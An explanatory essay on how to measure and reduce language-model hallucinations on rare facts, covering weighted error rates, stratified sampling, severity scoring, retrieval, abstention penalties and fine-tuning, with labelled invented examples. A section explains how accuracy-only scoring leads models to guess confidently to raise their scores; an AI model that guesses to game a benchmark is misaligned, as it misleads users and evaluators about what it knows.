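A plain hallucination rate gives the same weight to a false birthday that a reader corrects at once, a false birthday that ends up in a published family tree, and a false drug dose. To distinguish these errors, a tester can weight the errors in each stratum of questions by how often people ask such questions, how often readers miss the errors, and how much harm the missed errors do. Some weights can reverse the ranking that two models get from their plain hallucination rates.

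### The procedure

1. Sort a sample of real questions into strata by rarity, and estimate each stratum's share of use.
2. Test the model on each stratum and measure the share of questions it answers wrongly. Abstentions stay in the denominator, because the shares of use cover every question that people ask.
3. Multiply by the chance that a reader fails to notice an error in that stratum.
4. Multiply by the average cost of an unnoticed error there, and add up the strata.

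In symbols:

expected harm per question = sum over strata of (share of use × error rate × chance that an error goes unnoticed × cost of an unnoticed error)

The formula leaves out the time that readers spend correcting the errors they do notice, which a tester could add as a separate term.

Engineers have long ranked possible faults in machines in a similar way. In failure mode and effects analysis, they score each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. The trade publication Quality Digest calls this "bad math" because the scores are only ranks. A fault with a severity of 8 is worse than one with a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Barsalou (2022) explains in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that a newer standard sets priorities by a different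 measure. A tester can safely multiply shares of use, error rates and probabilities, but the objection to multiplying ranks applies to harm if she scores it from 1 to 5 instead of estimating it in money, hours or injuries.

### An example in which the ranking reverses

All the numbers in this example are invented. The two rows for unnoticed errors give them as a share of all questions.

| | Common facts | Less common facts | Rare facts | All questions |
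|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 90% | 8% | 2% | 100% |
| Chance that an error goes unnoticed | 20% | 50% | 90% | |
| Model A, error rate | 0.5% | 5% | 30% | 1.45% |
| Model A, unnoticed errors | 0.09% | 0.20% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| Model B, error rate | 0.2% | 4% | 45% | 1.40% |
| Model B, unnoticed errors | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.81% | 1.01% |

Model B has the lower average error rate, but its users miss more errors than Model A's users do. For Model A, the rarest 2% of questions account for 41% of all errors and 65% of the unnoticed ones. If every unnoticed error does the same harm, the last step, weighting by harm, doesn't change the ranking, and Model A is the better choice.

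Per 100,000 questions, Model B makes 270 fewer errors than Model A on common facts, 80 fewer on less common facts and 300 more on rare ones. The plain average counts all of these equally, so B comes out 50 errors ahead. A comes out ahead if errors on rare facts get enough extra weight, and "enough" depends on all three kinds of weight:

| Change to the example | Model A, unnoticed errors per 100,000 questions | Model B | Better model |
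|---|---|---|---|
| None | 830 | 1,006 | A |
| Readers miss half of the errors in every stratum | 725 | 700 | B |
| Readers miss 74%, 78% and 83% of errors | 1,143 | 1,130 | B |
| Rare facts make up 0.5% of questions, common ones 91.5% | 427 | 399 | B |
| An unnoticed error on a rare fact counts a fifth as much as any other | 398 | 358 | B |

The 74% and 83% in the third row come from the invented example about checking at the end of the previous section. Rare errors were still harder to catch, but the difference was too small to reverse the ranking.

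If only one of these numbers changes, Model A stays ahead as long as readers miss more than about 31% of the errors on rare facts, rare facts make up more than about 0.7% of questions, and an unnoticed error on a rare fact does more than about 35% as much harm as any other unnoticed error. If rare facts made up 2.4% of questions instead of 2%, Model A would also have the lower plain average.

If one model has a lower error rate in every stratum, its weighted error rate is lower under any weights, provided that the same weights apply to both models. The weights may differ between models because people agree with wrong answers more often when a chatbot has a warm style. Two models with the same error rates could therefore leave their users with different numbers of unnoticed errors.

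### How many rare questions a test needs

The example treats the error rates as known, but a tester has to estimate them, and a random sample contains few rare questions. Out of 1,000 random questions, about 20 would concern rare facts. If the model gets 6 of those 20 wrong, its error rate is 30%, and the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points

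The true rate could then be from about 10% to 50%, a range that includes the rates of both Model A and Model B. With 400 rare questions, the margin of error falls to about 4.5 percentage points.

Published evaluations have this problem. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, included only 12 harmless items whose language the software couldn't identify. The system wrongly flagged two of them, and the 95% interval for that error rate ran from 5% to 45%.

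The usual formula is unreliable for so few questions. If a model makes no errors on 20 questions, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the formula's intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples. A model with no errors on 20 questions could have a true error rate of up to 16% by the Wilson formula, and one with 6 errors could have a rate between 15% and 52%. They also advise treating each part of a large benchmark separately, since adding 10,000 questions about common facts doesn't make an estimate from 20 questions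 about rare facts more precise.

A tester who relied on random sampling would need about 20,000 questions to get 400 rare ones. Sampling each stratum separately takes far fewer questions, and the tester can then multiply each stratum's error rate by its share of use. Without this step, a pool of 400 questions from each stratum would give Model A an error rate of 11.8%, about eight times its real average.

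*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), which is about computer vision models, likewise found that sampling by stratum can give more precise estimates than simple random sampling. It compares two ways of dividing the questions among strata. Proportional allocation follows the shares of use, so a test of 1,000 questions would still contain only 20 rare ones. Neyman allocation gives more questions to strata that have more weight in the final figure or more varied results. To estimate Model A's rate of unnoticed errors, it would assign about 43% of the questions to common facts, 29% to less common ones and 28% to rare ones. An equal split does almost as well. With 1,200 questions, it estimates Model A's rate of 0.83% with a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.38 points for proportional allocation.

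Human reviews can be allocated similarly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that testers can use fewer human reviews overall by assigning fewer to strata where a model's grades closely predict human ones. The reduction is largest when those strata make up most of the test. Automatic grading seems likely to work well for common facts and badly for rare ones, because there is less evidence about rare facts. If so, most of the human reviews should go to the rare stratum.

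Comparing two models takes more questions than testing one. If the tester used separate questions for each model, she would need about 1,900 per model, split evenly between the strata, before the difference in unnoticed errors exceeded its margin of error. To show that Model B's plain average is 0.05 points lower, she would need more than 400,000 random questions per model. Asking both models the same questions would reduce these numbers. The calculation assumes that she knows the shares of use and the chances that readers miss an error, and nobody has measured how either varies with rarity.

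### Published ways of scoring severity

The harm from an error is easiest to estimate in medicine, where experts can judge what would happen to a patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, plus ten variants of each. For every case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how appropriate each was and how much harm a mistake would cause. In the overall score, a moderate error counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much.

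Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 8 and 24 because these gave a stable ranking of the models. That is a sensible choice for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Wu and colleagues caution that the harm rates come from ratings of selected cases and don't measure injuries to patients.

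More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any of the AI systems. An omission is not a hallucination, so a formula that counts only false statements would miss most of this harm and would rate a model that always abstains as harmless. Abstentions therefore need a weight too. Suppose Model A abstains on 40% of questions about rare facts and Model B on 10%. Per 100,000 questions, A leaves 600 more unanswered, while B makes 176 more unnoticed errors. B would do less harm if an abstention were more than about 29% as harmful as an unnoticed error.

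Outside medicine, *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions on a scale from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but a larger share of DeepSeek's errors were among the most severe. On the curves that Wang fitted to the severe end of the scale, the number of errors at or above a given severity fell with each additional point by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral.

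However, severity scores depend heavily on the scale. When Wang merged the nine levels of severity into five, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one. Wang found 31 pairs of models with similar error rates but clearly different severity curves when other models scored the answers, and 85 when humans did. The lower figure seems more reliable, because the human raters scored only about 35 answers from each of 15 models.

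*Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) uses a less demanding method. It looks for language that could harm a patient who acted on it, such as treatment instructions or mentions of high-risk drugs, without checking whether the medical claims are correct. Three models that looked similar on the surface had quite different risk profiles.

The harm from an error also depends on who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has evaluators rate how likely advice is to harm a particular user. Advice to take on a large debt, for example, gets the highest rating if the user has no income. Similarly, a false birthday for the deputy mayor may do far more harm to a probate lawyer than to a curious reader. A single average for the stratum hides that difference.

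Expected harm is an average, so it can hide rare disasters just as the plain error rate hides errors on rare facts. A thousand errors that each waste a minute add as much to it as one error that wastes a thousand minutes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a similar product of probability and severity for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score because a good average could conceal an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives the same formula and states that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Testers who weight errors should therefore also publish the rate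 of severe errors separately.

None of these evaluations sorts its questions by how rare the facts are or estimates how often readers would notice the errors. They show that testers can score severity, but not whether errors about rare facts are more or less harmful than other errors.

### The case for the plain average

If a test uses a random sample of real questions, the plain average is the chance that the next answer contains an error. A weighted average has a direct meaning only if its weights are right. Model B gives its users fewer false answers than Model A, so a company that wants to reduce the number of false answers should prefer Model B.

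The weights are also open to dispute, and they can decide the result. *BenchScope* (2026) combined six benchmarks into an overall ranking and tried 10,000 random sets of weights. The top model changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models reached first place. When the weights stayed close to equal, the top model changed in only 12%. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking tasks, recalculated its leaderboard under several other sets of weights, but no model moved more than one place. Testers can check how stable a ranking is by trying a range of plausible weights before they publish it.

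A developer who chose the weights after seeing the results could make either Model A or Model B the winner, as the table of changes shows. Using a plain average removes that choice, but the developer can still choose the questions. If the test left out the rarest 2%, the averages would fall to 0.87% for Model A and 0.51% for Model B, and B would look far better without any change to either model.

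Even a test built from real questions reflects only the people who asked them. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI, and 205 were versions of a question about how many Rs there are in "strawberry". Model rankings on simple queries and quick facts had a correlation of 0.76 with the overall ranking. On data processing, the correlation was only 0.60, and three Claude models from outside the overall top 20 ranked in the top five. The votes measure preference rather than accuracy, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight the categories that matter to them.

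*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they resemble. The model's plain average score on the benchmark can estimate either, but the estimate of the second has a wider margin of error. Neither shows how accurate the model is on a genealogist's questions unless the benchmark's questions resemble them.

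The average also affects what developers work on. Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations based on accuracy alone encourage hallucination by rewarding guessing. A plain hallucination rate avoids this, but it gives developers little reason to work on rare facts. Cutting Model A's error rate on common facts from 0.5% to 0.2% would lower its average by 0.27 percentage points. Getting the same improvement from rare facts would require cutting the error rate on them from 30% to 16.5%.

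### Reporting each stratum separately

Testers who publish the counts for each stratum, along with its share of use, don't have to choose between a plain average and a weighted one, because readers can calculate the plain average or apply their own weights. Someone who asks only about rare facts can ignore the other strata and see that Model A's 30% is better than Model B's 45%.

In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) recommend that testers break down results by how frequent a fact is, how critical its field is or how important it is for representing different groups. As one example of what an average can hide, they describe a medical imaging system with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare, aggressive cancer. They also write that industry leaderboards rarely publish such breakdowns, though they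 cite only one source for this. Standard benchmarks draw many of their questions from exams and trivia, so some of the rarest facts, such as local histories, are practically absent, and breaking down the results cannot show how accurate models are on them.

Some research papers report results by rarity, as Head-to-Tail and the RiDiC test did. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025), a test of Bengali cultural knowledge, divided its results into five groups by the popularity of the term and found that accuracy generally rose with popularity in all six models. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), a study of Japanese verb forms, summarizes such results with a disparity ratio, which is a group's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. The two systems in the study were about 98% accurate overall, but their errors clustered in rare types of verb. In the invented example, Model A's ratio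 is about 21 for rare facts and 0.3 for common ones. The ratio requires no judgments about detection or harm, but it measures how concentrated the errors are rather than how good the model is. If Model A stopped making errors on common facts, its ratio for rare facts would rise to 30, even though the model had improved.

Testers could instead rank models by their error rate in the worst stratum. This also avoids disputed weights, but it ignores the other strata. A model that was wrong on 29% of rare facts and 10% of all others would rank above Model A. The worst result may also be due to chance. If a model had a true error rate of 5% in each of 20 strata and the tester asked 100 questions per stratum, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one stratum showed a rate of 9% or more.

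Even a full breakdown depends on where the tester sets the boundaries between strata. If she merged the two rarer strata of the example, Model A's error rate in the combined stratum would be 10%, and the breakdown would no longer show the 30% rate. Badhe and colleagues point out that something rare on the web may be basic knowledge in contract law or materials science.

A breakdown also can't show how many errors readers miss or how much harm those errors do. A company choosing one model for all its customers still has to decide how many extra errors on common facts it would accept to avoid one on a rare fact. With Models A and B, the choice is between 350 more errors on the other facts and 300 more on rare ones.

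## Reducing errors on rare facts and confirming the result

A developer who wants fewer hallucinations can give the model documents to answer from, get it to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, or change what it learns in post-training. (Thinking before answering also helps, though mainly with facts the model has already stored.) Any of these can lower the average hallucination rate without reducing errors on rare facts, such as the name of a deputy mayor.

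### How retrieval weakens the link with rarity

With retrieval, the model doesn't need to have stored the deputy mayor's birthday. A search program compares the question with a collection of documents, picks the passages that match best and adds them to the prompt, and the model copies the date from the obituary. The number of training texts that gave the date no longer matters, as long as the search program finds a document that gives it.

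In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues first simulated a perfect search by pairing each Natural Questions item with a 300-word Wikipedia extract containing the answer. The accuracy of GPT-Neo models rose most on questions with few matching training documents, and the models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. People had also done better on rare facts, probably because questions about them tend to be simpler once the text is at hand.

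The researchers then used a real search program, BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question. When the prompt included the top three passages, the models no longer had low accuracy on rare facts. BM25 found the right passage slightly less often when few documents covered the fact, so rarity still had some effect, now through the search rather than the model.

Retrieval can also do harm. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports how GPT-3's answers to the PopQA questions changed when Mallen and colleagues added one Wikipedia paragraph to each prompt:

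| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by a net 7 percentage points, but it turned right answers into wrong ones on 10% of all questions, or about 29% of those GPT-3 had answered correctly without it. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped and in only 14% of those where it hurt. Retrieval helped most with unpopular subjects. It brought little benefit with popular ones, where a misleading paragraph sometimes made GPT-3 change a correct answer to a wrong one.

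Mallen and colleagues therefore searched only when the subject's page views fell below a cutoff. For each type of question, they chose the cutoff that gave the highest accuracy on practice questions. The best version, which combined retrieved paragraphs with background paragraphs that GPT-3 wrote, got 46.5% of the questions right, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

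A rule like this could skip the search on a question about Einstein's landlord because Einstein is popular. Separate cutoffs for each type of question reduce this problem, since a developer can set the cutoff for questions about landlords high enough that the model always searches.

### Newer models with search

*ADAM* (Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest recent comparison by popularity. It tests models on multiple-choice questions about people from more than 200 countries, with and without a search of the paper's own database of four million people. The table shows one model's accuracy on questions that ask for a fact and on questions that apply facts to a new situation.

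| Popularity of the person | Recall, without search | Recall, with search | Application, without search | Application, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73.2% | 98.3% | 89.7% | 95.2% |
| Medium | 82.4% | 99.3% | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| High | 89.5% | 98.2% | 97.2% | 91.1% |

Search eliminated the gap between obscure and famous people on recall questions. On application questions, it improved answers about obscure people but worsened answers about famous ones, much as it had with GPT-3. The recall result is close to a best case, because the questions came from the same database that the model searched. Everyone in the database also has an English Wikipedia page, which the deputy mayor probably doesn't.

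*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) found a large accuracy gap between popular and obscure subjects even with retrieval. On questions about images, a retrieval system scored 74.3% for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. A second retrieval system had nearly the same gap. The breakdown doesn't include scores without retrieval, so the gap may have been larger without it.

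The researchers also sorted 1,200 failures by hand. In 26% of them the subject was missing from the collection, in 12% the search missed a subject that was there, and in 8% the model had the right passage and still answered wrongly. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* attributes the gap to the collection because two different systems showed the same gap. That is plausible, but any other difficulty with obscure subjects, such as recognizing them in a picture, would also affect both systems.

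In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured hallucinations in long answers with and without web search. They held three-turn conversations with models about law, research, medicine and programming, and required a citation for each factual claim except in programming. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. GPT-5.2 did not improve on legal questions, where its rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

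For the research questions, the study separates claims whose reference was wrong from claims that the cited source didn't support:

| Model | Wrong reference, without search | With search | Unsupported claim, without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search fixed most of the wrong references but left many unsupported claims. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because paper titles appear on many websites, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. The models also couldn't open PDF files from the links they found. A user who checks only that the reference exists would overestimate how much search helped.

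Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, but the published results with search don't separate the two groups. The programming questions allow a rough comparison between common and less common subjects instead. With search, the share of GPT-5.2's answers that contained invented code fell from 30% to 11% for Python and from 35% to 18% for Elixir, a much less common language. With about 150 answers per language, the remaining difference between the two could be due to chance.

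### Where the search itself fails

Many newer search programs match passages by meaning. They turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works well for paraphrases but badly for unusual names. *RPDR* (2026) describes searches for rare names in which the program mostly matched the common word "John" and returned passages about somebody else. Similarly, Mallen and colleagues found that searching by meaning worked better on PopQA overall than BM25, which matches the words themselves, but that BM25 did better on the least popular subjects. Matching words doesn't help, though, when two people share a name.

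Search programs have trouble finding some subjects whatever the question. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a program ranks a subject's Wikipedia paragraph in the top 50 of 800 when the query is a related subject. For example, a search for Romanesque architecture should find a Romanesque church. Contriever, the program Mallen and colleagues used to search by meaning, succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for picking at random. These queries are harder than questions that name the church, so the 11% probably understates how often ordinary searches succeed.

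The subjects' embeddings alone were enough for the researchers to predict which ones a program would miss. Adding background from Wikipedia to documents about those subjects improved search results on three benchmarks by a few points. The researchers didn't compare the popularity of missed and found subjects, so the study doesn't establish that the missed subjects are the rare ones. The method also works only for subjects that have a Wikipedia paragraph to add.

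Jung and Gonen point out two further limits, though they didn't measure either. In languages with little text online, a search may find nothing about a real subject, and the model may then abstain on a question it should have answered. Some organizations, including hospitals and security agencies, can't let a model search the web because the question is private or the system is offline. Errors in these places can be especially harmful.

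If the only obituary isn't online, no search program will find it. The best remaining outcome is an abstention.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. A random guess at a deputy mayor's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while an abstention has none. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may score an abstention below a reasonable answer that contains hallucinations.

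Developers choose between models partly by these scores, which favors models that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

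p − L(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, or when p(1 + L) > L. The model should therefore answer only if p is above the threshold

t = L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. With L = 9, the threshold rises to 9/10, or 90%, and the same answer is worth 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 point, so the model should abstain.

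A penalty for wrong answers mostly affects answers about rare facts. A model that is 99% likely to be right about a capital city should answer at either penalty, while one that is 30% likely to be right about a birthday should abstain at both. The penalty works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy on rare facts.

### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on the SimpleQA questions with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains. The shares of wrong answers in this table are calculated from the published scores.

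| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst ratio of the four models, losing 10 right answers and avoiding 19 wrong ones per 100 questions. Even for that model, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

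The researchers then used what they call an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the prompt, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 0, a model has no reason to abstain, so the check instead picked the better of the two answers. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty, including 0, so developers no longer had to accept lower accuracy to adopt it.

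With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%, but fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

None of these results are broken down by how rare the facts are. The consistency check should work well on a birthday that the model guesses differently each time, but it will miss any false answer that the model repeats. In an earlier test, two small models repeated most of their confident errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so a model that behaves well when given a stated penalty may not do so on ordinary questions.

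### What abstaining costs

Every abstention rule withholds some right answers. One way to count them is to tell a model that often abstains to guess instead. When Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. Most people would prefer the abstentions. Claude Opus 4.5 had abstained on about 33% of the questions, and telling it to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it could apparently have correctly answered roughly a quarter of the questions on which it had abstained.

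Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented items and more likely to hallucinate when asked about real but obscure ones. They asked about artworks by lesser-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations, then asked the same questions about artworks and papers that don't exist. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure item leaves some trace in training data, enough to prompt a guess. If so, testing an abstention remedy on invented names could overstate how well it works on rare facts.

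In the same test, GPT-5.2 abstained more with thinking than without it, especially on the obscure items, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

### Post-training on unfamiliar facts

A developer might instead try to teach a model the missing facts in post-training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that this can make the model less accurate on facts it had already learned.

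Researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S a large set of Wikidata questions and collected 170 answers to each. If none of the 170 was right, they classed the fact as unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and the damage appeared when training went on long enough for the model to learn the unknown facts. After 50 passes through a set of only unknown facts, its accuracy on the test questions was 25.8%, compared with 37.5% when the researchers stopped early. On test facts that it had reliably recalled before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Fifty passes through a set of facts that the model had sometimes recalled did almost no harm. The damage also spread to other kinds of questions, so training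 on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

So a developer who adds thousands of obscure birthdays this way may correct the model's answers about them but cause errors about some famous ones. Gekhman and colleagues interpret the result as the model learning to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later research with another explanation, that learning new facts makes a model more likely to give the newly learned answers even in unrelated contexts.

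"Unknown" here means that the model never produced the answer, not that the fact is rare. The model may have stored some of these facts without being able to recall them. But popularity does seem to matter. In a study by Ghosal and colleagues (2024), which Gekhman and colleagues cite, models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on unpopular ones.

Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoids most of the damage, but neither teaches the model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues instead kept the unknown facts, which made up half of one training set, and changed their answers to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. As shares of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% and right answers from 43% to 36%. The model therefore lost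 about 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 35 wrong ones, a better ratio than any in the consistency experiment, though the two experiments used different models and questions.

These findings all come from one 2023 model and short questions. Llama 3's developers still adopted the idea and aligned their post-training examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Comparing each stratum before and after

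To find out whether a remedy worked on rare facts, a tester can ask the same questions before and after applying it and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for common and rare facts. In an invented example, 95% of the questions concern common facts and 5% concern rare ones. The original model gets 2% of the common questions and 35% of the rare ones wrong.

| Version | Average wrong | Common, wrong | Rare, right | Rare, wrong | Rare, abstained |
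|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.65% | 2% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| After better training on common facts | 2.70% | 1% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| After adding search | 2.70% | 2% | 62% | 16% | 22% |
| After training it to abstain more | 2.70% | 2% | 33% | 16% | 51% |

All three remedies reduce the average error rate by the same amount, but better training on common facts does not help a genealogist. Search and abstention both cut her wrong answers by more than half. Search also gives her more right answers, while abstention withholds some she used to get.

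An overall score shows only the net change. Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers, for example, but made another 10% wrong. The tester should therefore also record how the result changed for each question. The questions that went from right to wrong are worth reading individually, because they often reveal the cause, such as a search that returned someone else with the same name.

The test should match the model's real use, including the language and whether the model can search. Some questions should come from outside the collection the model searches, so that the test includes cases where retrieval has nothing to find. The questions should also differ from those the developer used to choose a cutoff or a penalty, because a setting tuned to particular questions will look better on them than on new ones.

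The tester also needs enough rare questions to detect a change, which again means sampling them separately. Suppose the tester asks 400 rare questions, and search turns 90 wrong answers into right ones or abstentions while causing 14 new errors. The error rate falls by 19 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points.
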